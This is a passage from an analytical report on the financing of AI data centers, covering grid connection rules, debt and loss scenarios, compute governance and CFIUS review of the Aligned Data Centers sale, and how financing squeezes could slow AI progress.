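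PJM also wants data centers to stay connected during brief faults. On 22 July, the day after the Aligned sale closed, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers switched to their own generators after a routine disturbance on the grid. PJM (2026) calls this the largest such event in its history. When that much demand disappears at once, power plants produce too much electricity, which can disturb voltage and frequency far away. The new requirement would protect other customers, but some developers may have to buy or adjust equipment to meet it.

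Texas runs most of its grid separately and sets its own rules. Senate Bill 6, a state law from June 2025, requires new users of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether they have made a similar request for power elsewhere in the state. Those that connect from 2026 onwards must also let the grid operator cut their power in an emergency. The fee is trivial for a project that costs over a billion dollars, so the disclosure rule probably does more to expose developers who ask several utilities for power but intend to build only once.

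### What a delay costs

Late data centers affect tenants as well as developers. In October 2026, Microsoft cut its capital spending figure from $175 billion to $170 billion and attributed the cut to delayed "third party capacity deliveries", according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft records a finance lease when it gets the use of a building, so a delay can push the recorded spending into the next year even if Microsoft still wants the space.

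The cut was only about 3%, and deliveries can be late because of slow construction or missing equipment as well as a lack of power. Still, Microsoft blamed its suppliers, which suggests short supply more than weak demand.

Suppose a developer builds a 100 MW site for $1.2 billion. The owners put in $360 million and borrow the other $840 million at 6.5%, so they pay $54.6 million a year in interest. Rent from a tenant leaves $120 million a year after running costs. The returns below are before tax and principal repayments.

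| Illustrative case, $ million a year | Rent after running costs | Interest | Left for owners | Return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site opens on time | 120 | 54.6 | 65.4 | 18% |
| Rent is 30% lower | 84 | 54.6 | 29.4 | 8% |
| Site waits a year for power | 0 | 54.6 | −54.6 | −15% |

Debt magnifies both the owners' gains and their losses. Here a 30% drop in rent cuts the owners' income by 55%. A delay is worse while it lasts, and it may also allow the tenant to claim compensation or cancel the lease.

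The same figures show why land with secured power costs more. If a site gets power three years sooner, its owners collect an extra $196 million over those years, though this is partly offset by what they could have earned by investing their money elsewhere while they waited. At Shippingport's price, land for 100 MW costs only about $11 million, so a developer could pay several times as much for a site with an earlier connection and still be better off than if it had waited.

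Refinancing can hurt the owners even when the rent comfortably covers the interest. Suppose buyers of finished data centers accept a yearly rent of 7.5% of the purchase price. At full rent, the site is worth $1.6 billion. If the rent is 30% lower, the site is worth $1.12 billion, and a new lender who lends 70% of that will provide $784 million. The owners then have to find another $56 million to repay the old $840 million loan. If buyers also become more cautious and want 10%, the site is worth only $840 million, so the owners' stake is worth nothing even though the tenant is still paying.

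### The warnings

In October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI companies' shares looked expensive and that a sharp fall had become more likely. It said that power shortages, or technical breakthroughs that changed how much computing infrastructure AI needs, could trigger a fall. Either would hurt a developer like Aligned. In December 2025 the Bank cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half coming from outside investors, mostly as debt.

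In January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, reported that private credit funds charged AI companies about as much as other borrowers, while share prices implied very fast growth. They concluded that either the lenders were underestimating the risk or shareholders were expecting too much.

In October 2025, the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the AI boom to the dot-com boom but argued that a crash would mostly hurt shareholders, because companies were not relying on debt. This argument is much weaker now that hyperscalers are borrowing heavily to cover their spending.

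The strongest argument for worry is that data centers last for decades, but the AI revenue that has to pay for them is only a few years old, and many developers are building at once for the same few tenants. Aligned alone is investing more than $45 billion in 57 American data centers and will need tens of billions more, according to Robinson. If AI revenue disappoints, or if labs learn to do the same work with far fewer chips, those tenants will all cut back at once. Developers would then compete for new tenants, and rents would fall everywhere.

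AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. The drop makes selling new shares a more expensive way to raise money, so companies may borrow more, but it does not mean that data centers are standing empty. The effect on data center borrowing costs is less clear. Investors were eager to buy Aligned's bonds in July, before AI shares fell. Calibrant's November loan suggests that lenders were still willing to fund the sector, but it was too small to show much about the cost of borrowing billions.

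### The replies

BlackRock's Larry Fink, whose firm earns fees from such investments, said in Davos in January 2026 that he expected some big failures in AI but did not think it was a bubble. He also argued that Western economies had to invest heavily to compete with China. Even if he is right on both points, Aligned's owners could lose money, because one of the failures might be a tenant. Competition with China may be a good reason for a government to want more data centers, but it doesn't guarantee their owners rental income.

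Ben Way, who led Macquarie Asset Management when it agreed to sell Aligned, said the sale was not a warning sign. His statement is weak evidence, because almost any seller would say the same. The age of the funds that owned Aligned is stronger evidence for his claim. Macquarie also invested in Calibrant, which does business with data centers, but that investment is far smaller than the one in Aligned was.

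Leases are better evidence than either man's opinion. In the first half of 2025, tenants had already leased about three-quarters of the capacity under construction in the main North American markets, according to the property broker CBRE. Most developers therefore had tenants before they finished building. Demand still looked strong in October 2026, when Amazon said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years, as Fitzgerald reports.

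But a lease only moves the risk of weak demand from the landlord to the tenant. A hyperscaler that leases too much space can still pay the rent, and Aligned's lenders may never notice, but a neocloud that loses its main customer may stop paying. The share of space leased in advance is therefore much less reassuring if young companies with large debts have leased a lot of it.

### Do power shortages prevent overbuilding?

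Electricity shortages probably protect the owners of powered data centers in the short run. A developer can't open a data center without power, so owners who already have it face less competition. If a tenant leaves, another may be waiting. This gives Aligned's operating sites good protection over the next year or two.

The power shortage gives less protection to sites that open later. Shippingport's first building is due in 2029, and a developer who asks for a grid connection now may wait longer than that. Developers and lenders commit money because power is scarce now, but the new capacity arrives years later, when demand may have changed. Office developers often make this mistake, starting towers when rents are high and finishing them after rents have fallen. A long wait for power further lengthens the time between the decision to build and the opening.

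On-site power also weakens the limit. If fuel cells work well at Shippingport, other developers will install them, and slow utilities will hold back construction less. Faster reviews in PJM would have a similar effect and could bring many sites online within a few years of each other.

The scale of the shortage is also uncertain. In September 2026, PJM was preparing to buy extra power supplies because it had missed its target for spare generating capacity (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*, 2026). It delayed the purchase after FERC approved only part of the plan. By November, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought PJM might buy as little as 630 MW, down from an original target of 6,800 MW (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). The reduction came after utilities lowered their forecasts for large users.

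Lower forecasts show that planned data centers are a poor guide to how much power the region will need. They don't prove that demand for AI is weak, because utilities may have removed duplicate requests or pushed real projects into later years. On balance, power shortages delay overbuilding more than they prevent it, and investors who value sites on the assumption of a long shortage could easily pay too much.

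### Who loses first

Suppose the tenant of the 100 MW site goes bankrupt and the best replacement will pay only half the rent, or $60 million a year. That still covers the interest, but it leaves the owners with a return of 1.5%. If the loan then falls due and nobody will refinance it, the lenders can force a sale. A buyer who wants a 10% annual return will pay $600 million. The owners lose their entire $360 million, and the lenders lose $240 million of the $840 million they are owed.

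As Aligned's owners, AIP, MGX and GIP would lose money first. Their backers are Gulf state funds and the institutions that invest with BlackRock. Pension funds commonly invest in infrastructure funds like GIP's, so some pension savers may be among the first to lose money.

Lenders take losses next, in the order their contracts set. Suppose $700 million of the $840 million loan is senior and $140 million is junior. After a $600 million sale, the junior lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose $100 million, or 14%. Aligned's March credit facility and July bonds each rely on several properties, so rent from the others can replace the rent lost if one tenant fails. This helps much less if a fall in AI demand hits many tenants at once.

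Insurers and pension funds are among Aligned's lenders, but their losses do not always pass straight to the people they serve. An insurer has to absorb losses with its own capital before policyholders go unpaid. If a pension fund promises a set income, the employer normally has to cover any shortfall. Workers whose pensions depend directly on investment returns lack this protection, although a single data center is likely to be a tiny part of their savings.

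Electricity customers can lose money on data centers they never invested in. Utilities and power companies build for the demand they expect, and if a planned data center never opens, they may recover the cost through other customers' bills. In October 2026 the US Department of Energy urged better tracking of projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel, according to *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026). The department said this could help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

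## What the financing means for compute governance and forecasting

The investors, lenders and tenants who share the financial risk of a data center also share control over it. This matters for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips, data centers and cloud services it needs. A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous training run has to find a company that knows about the run and can halt it. Aligned's new owners could probably shut a building down, but they would not normally know what its chips were doing.

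### Why governments look to compute

In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues argued that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, which are hard to hide and easy to count. Few companies make these chips, so governments can also keep the chips from particular buyers.

A month later, *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed using cloud companies as intermediaries, much as governments use banks to catch money launderers. Cloud companies would protect AI systems from theft, keep records of large customers, check what those customers report, and cut off any who break the rules. They already have billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. From these they can probably tell training from inference (running a finished model for users) and estimate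 how much compute a customer has used. Without access to the customer's code and data, they cannot tell what data a model was trained on or whether its developer ran a particular safety test.

The paper's main example was Executive Order 14110, under which the US government planned to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any who trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Later laws have mostly put duties on AI developers rather than cloud companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵. Both laws use compute to decide which models to cover, but they rely mainly on developers to report it.

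The United States still had no single set of rules for data centers in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026). Landlords like Aligned face a growing mix of rules on foreign investment, data, exports and suppliers. Legislators in 30 states also introduced over 300 data center bills in the first weeks of 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* (2026).

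Security is the best fit for a landlord among the roles that Heim and colleagues describe. A developer can guard the doors and the cooling system without knowing anything about a tenant's models. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) warns developers that foreign adversaries target data centers because the buildings hold sensitive data and advanced chips and have control systems that attackers can manipulate.

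### Who can see and stop what

Lake Mariner, a data center site in New York State, shows how many companies one project can involve. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes its financing. The developer, TeraWulf, set up project companies that borrowed $3.2 billion and own the buildings. A cloud operator, Fluidstack, rents the buildings and supplies the capacity to the AI lab Anthropic. Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Another company is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for its sites.

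The table below lists what each kind of company can probably see and stop. It is partly inferred from the companies' roles, since the full contracts are not public.

| Party | What it can probably see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | The model, its training data and its test results | A single training run |
| Cloud operator | The customer, its hardware use, and probably whether it is training a model | One customer's access |
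| Developer | The tenant, the power drawn and who enters | Power to a hall or building |
| Chip owner | Where the chips are and whether lease payments arrive | Use of the chips, usually only after a default |
| Lender | Construction progress and financial reports | New loans; after a default, it can seize the collateral |
| Investment fund | Budgets, major leases and building plans | New investment; it can also replace managers |

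Aligned belongs in the developer row. Aligned Data Centers' *Gigascale AI Campuses* describes services for tenants ranging from site selection and energy to fitting out and running the building, none of which requires Aligned to inspect the tenants' computing. A tenant that is a hyperscaler is usually also the cloud operator, and sometimes the lab as well.

A landlord can still estimate a tenant's computing capacity from its electricity use. Epoch AI estimates that two of the largest AI sites, Colossus 2 in Memphis and Stargate's Abilene campus, hold the equivalent of about 1,200 Nvidia H100 chips per megawatt of computing equipment. A tenant with 100 MW of similar equipment could pass California's threshold in about 12 days if its chips ran at 40% of their theoretical speed. Aligned could therefore tell a regulator which tenants could train a model above the threshold, but not which of them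 are doing so.

Even the amount of compute is uncertain if the landlord doesn't know which chips a tenant uses. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 26% more power for computing than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, because Amazon uses different chips.

Cutting the power is also a crude way to enforce a rule, because it would stop every customer in the building, while a cloud operator can suspend a single account. The tenant might sue unless the law had required the shutoff.

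### Does this kind of ownership help regulators?

Concentrated ownership of AI chips could make compute easier to govern, because a regulator would have fewer companies to deal with. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

The Aligned sale changed little for compute governance. The same company runs Aligned's campuses as before the sale, with the same managers. The main change is that BlackRock now has a stake in Aligned as well as in Meta's El Paso campus, so a government could press one asset manager about both. BlackRock could attach conditions to new funding, but it doesn't operate the tenants' chips.

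Layers of ownership could instead make compute harder to govern, by letting each company claim that another is responsible. At Lake Mariner, a regulator looking for records might have to approach the developer, the cloud operator, the lab and the owner of the chips. A law could remove most of this confusion by making whoever operates the chips responsible, just as airlines have to check their passengers even when they lease the plane. The law would also have to cover changes of operator, since Google can take over the Lake Mariner lease after a default.

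Investors' interest in continued growth is harder to remove through legislation. If a government paused large training runs for six months, Aligned's tenants would probably still owe rent, so its owners would lose little. The labs would be under more pressure. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay for its leased chips for five years. But labs could use idle training chips to serve customers.

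A long slowdown would hurt Aligned's owners much more, because their purchase included plans for future sites. Yet a limit on new construction could benefit them by making finished buildings like theirs scarcer. Their incentives therefore depend on the kind of rule. This is an inference from how they make money, not evidence of what they have lobbied for.

### Foreign state investors

MGX, the Kuwait Investment Authority and Temasek all invest foreign state money. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It can clear a deal, require conditions or ask the president to block it. Morgan Lewis' *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) explains that CFIUS may review a data center deal for several reasons, including if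 the site holds sensitive personal data or serves government customers. Aligned Data Centers advertises services for federal customers.

Neither the buyers' announcements nor their lawyers' accounts mention a CFIUS review of the Aligned purchase or any conditions. Data Center Frontier's *BlackRock-Led Consortium to Acquire Aligned Data Centers* (2025) expected a review but gave no source, and the site's staff made parts of the article with GPT-5. The buyers said only that the deal needed "regulatory approvals". Brazil had cleared the purchase by 13 January 2026, according to BNamericas' *Brazil greenlights US$40bn Aligned Data Centers deal* (2026). The seller's lawyers, in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Completed US$40 Billion Sale of Aligned Data Centers* (2026), list work on US antitrust law and on foreign-investment rules outside the United States, but not on CFIUS.

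This silence is weak evidence that no review took place, because the law requires CFIUS to keep filings confidential. A review is likely, since Milbank's team for the Kuwaiti investor included national security lawyers, and large buyers have a strong reason to seek clearance for a deal that the government could later unwind. Lapses in government funding delayed many CFIUS reviews in 2025 and 2026, which could explain why the sale closed late, though many other things could too.

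Even if CFIUS imposed conditions, outsiders would probably not learn what they were. *CFIUS at 50* (2026), by the buyers' law firm, Kirkland & Ellis, summarizes the committee's report for 2025. Investors filed 207 full notices that year, 18 of them from the United Arab Emirates. Across all countries, CFIUS cleared 15 notices with conditions, and it did not publish the terms of any of them.

The firm now expects CFIUS to treat foreign investment in US data centers as "presumptively sensitive" and to impose conditions such as limits on investors' access, approved suppliers and a requirement that Americans run the site. CFIUS can also require a proxy agreement, under which a person it approves votes on the foreign investor's behalf. If MGX accepted terms like these, it could profit from Aligned without being able to direct the company or inspect its tenants.

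The US government also wanted this money. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large and powerful as those it builds at home. That made CFIUS less likely to block MGX outright, though it could still have limited MGX's access.

CFIUS conditions address risks from foreign owners, so they would not stop an American lab from training a dangerous model at an Aligned site. But they show that the government can impose access rules on a data center and inspect it for years afterwards, as a compute governance scheme might require. Inspections are a weak point, since CFIUS monitored 234 agreements in 2025 but made only 40 site visits, about half as many as in 2024.

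### Why deal totals mislead forecasters

Forecasters often use spending on data centers to estimate how much computing capacity AI companies will have. S&P Global's *Private equity investment surge sends US data center deals to 5-year high* (2026) counted $45.7 billion of private equity investment in US data centers in 2025, the most in at least five years. But $40 billion of that was the planned purchase of Aligned, which did not close until 2026 and mostly paid for an existing company. Without it, the total is $5.7 billion. The $40 billion also includes Aligned's sites in Latin America, although the total is meant to cover only the United States.

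A forecaster who adds up company spending can also count the same campus twice, if Aligned builds it and a hyperscaler records its lease as capex. Other leases never appear in capex. EnterpriseAM reported that Larry Fink presented keeping data centers off tenants' balance sheets as an attraction of the Aligned deal.

Counting sites can also overstate available computing capacity. S&P Global counted 3,988 US data centers in the third quarter of 2025, but only 2,615 were operating. Another 265 were under construction, and about four times as many, 1,108, were only planned.

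A better forecast starts with the cost of a working site. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts this at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. Of that, about $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utilities. At these prices, tenants would have to spend about $37 billion to equip the data centers built with the $17 billion of construction that Aligned's growth capital might support.

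### Measuring what is running

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual sites. In late November 2026 its database covered 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overheads. Colossus 2 was the largest at 1,246 MW, followed by New Carlisle at 1,037 MW.

Planned capacity can be much higher than current capacity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects that New Carlisle will reach 1,925 MW in 2028. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should overtake it that year with 2,263 MW. A forecaster who used New Carlisle's planned figure for today would overestimate its current capacity by 86%.

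Epoch's researchers find sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. They count the cooling units, and often the fans on each unit, to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so cooling capacity gives a good estimate of IT power. The researchers combine this with data on which chips the owner has bought to estimate computing capacity. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit.

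The method can also fail badly. The researchers once estimated 1.5 GW for a building at Fairwater because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside to count. Epoch expects its estimates of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW could easily be 750 MW or 1,350 MW. Epoch also estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

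These estimates are far more useful to a forecaster than Aligned's 6.4 GW total. But Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, because labs and cloud companies keep their agreements secret. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs' work, as Epoch argues elsewhere, so forecasters can't treat total capacity as the amount those labs will have.

### How a financing squeeze could slow AI progress

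Epoch concluded in August 2026 that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute. Its evidence is that lenders committed nearly $50 billion to chips and data centers for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue when it announced the plan. The Information, in an article about a panel of executives from three neoclouds, says instead that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. Both can be right, since neoclouds usually find it harder to borrow than a lab backed by Google and Broadcom.

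But Epoch's evidence predates the autumn fall in AI shares, and most of Anthropic's financing relied on guarantees from those two companies. Broadcom supports $30 billion of the chip debt. A fall in demand for AI could weaken the guarantors at the same time as the labs, making the guarantees less reassuring to lenders.

Higher interest rates alone would have a modest effect. Most of the chip debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75%, while the riskier part without its support pays 8.5%. A lab that borrows $26 billion to equip a gigawatt and repays it evenly over five years would pay about $6.1 billion a year at 5.75% and about $6.6 billion at 8.5%. With a fixed budget, it would get 7% fewer chips at the higher rate. If its compute normally quadruples every year, that would delay its growth by less than three weeks. Progress would slow much more if lenders refused to lend.

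A refusal would also take time to have an effect. Builders need up to two years to turn empty land into a large AI data center, and many of the sites due to open in 2027 are already financed.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, the time a person needs to complete software tasks that an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

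In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A, so Y = F(AC). Labs improve their algorithms by running experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ, with β and λ above zero.

If E stays fixed, the percentage gains in efficiency shrink as A rises. Labs therefore need more and more compute to keep improving their algorithms at a steady rate. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.

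Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates, from which the researchers infer that F is a power law: a given percentage increase in AC always produces the same percentage increase in Y, up to a constant factor γ. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute.

Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of time horizons. Because growth is exponential, halving the rate means that compute that quadrupled every year would instead double every year. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would instead double every 14, and eight doublings would take more than nine years instead of less than five. When the researchers also allow for growth in labs' research staff, halving compute growth slows the growth of time horizons by about 45% rather than 50%.

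In OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, compute growth slows after about 2028. Under the model, agents that complete one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger part of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins. These dates depend on a forecast that is now more than a year old, so the relationship between compute and progress is more useful than the dates.

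The researchers tested part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used similar algorithms but different amounts of compute. Time horizon rose with compute at a fairly constant rate, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each family and benchmark. But most of these time horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the gains leveled off a little for the largest models. If that leveling off is real, a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress by more than the main forecast predicts.

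Better algorithms could offset some of the delay. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic improvements make training about 3.5 times as efficient each year, with a range of about 2 to 37 times. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, expect companies short of compute to invest more in algorithms, which would partly make up for the shortage. They also expect AI to take over much of AI research once agents can handle tasks that take a person tens of hours.

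The disagreement is mainly about what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues assume the limit is compute for experiments, so in their model a financing squeeze also slows the search for better algorithms. They explicitly rule out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster without more chips. If AI researchers can find better algorithms with few experiments, the model overstates the harm from a squeeze. Labs could also reduce the harm by moving chips from serving users to research, although they would lose some of the revenue that persuades lenders to fund the next data center.
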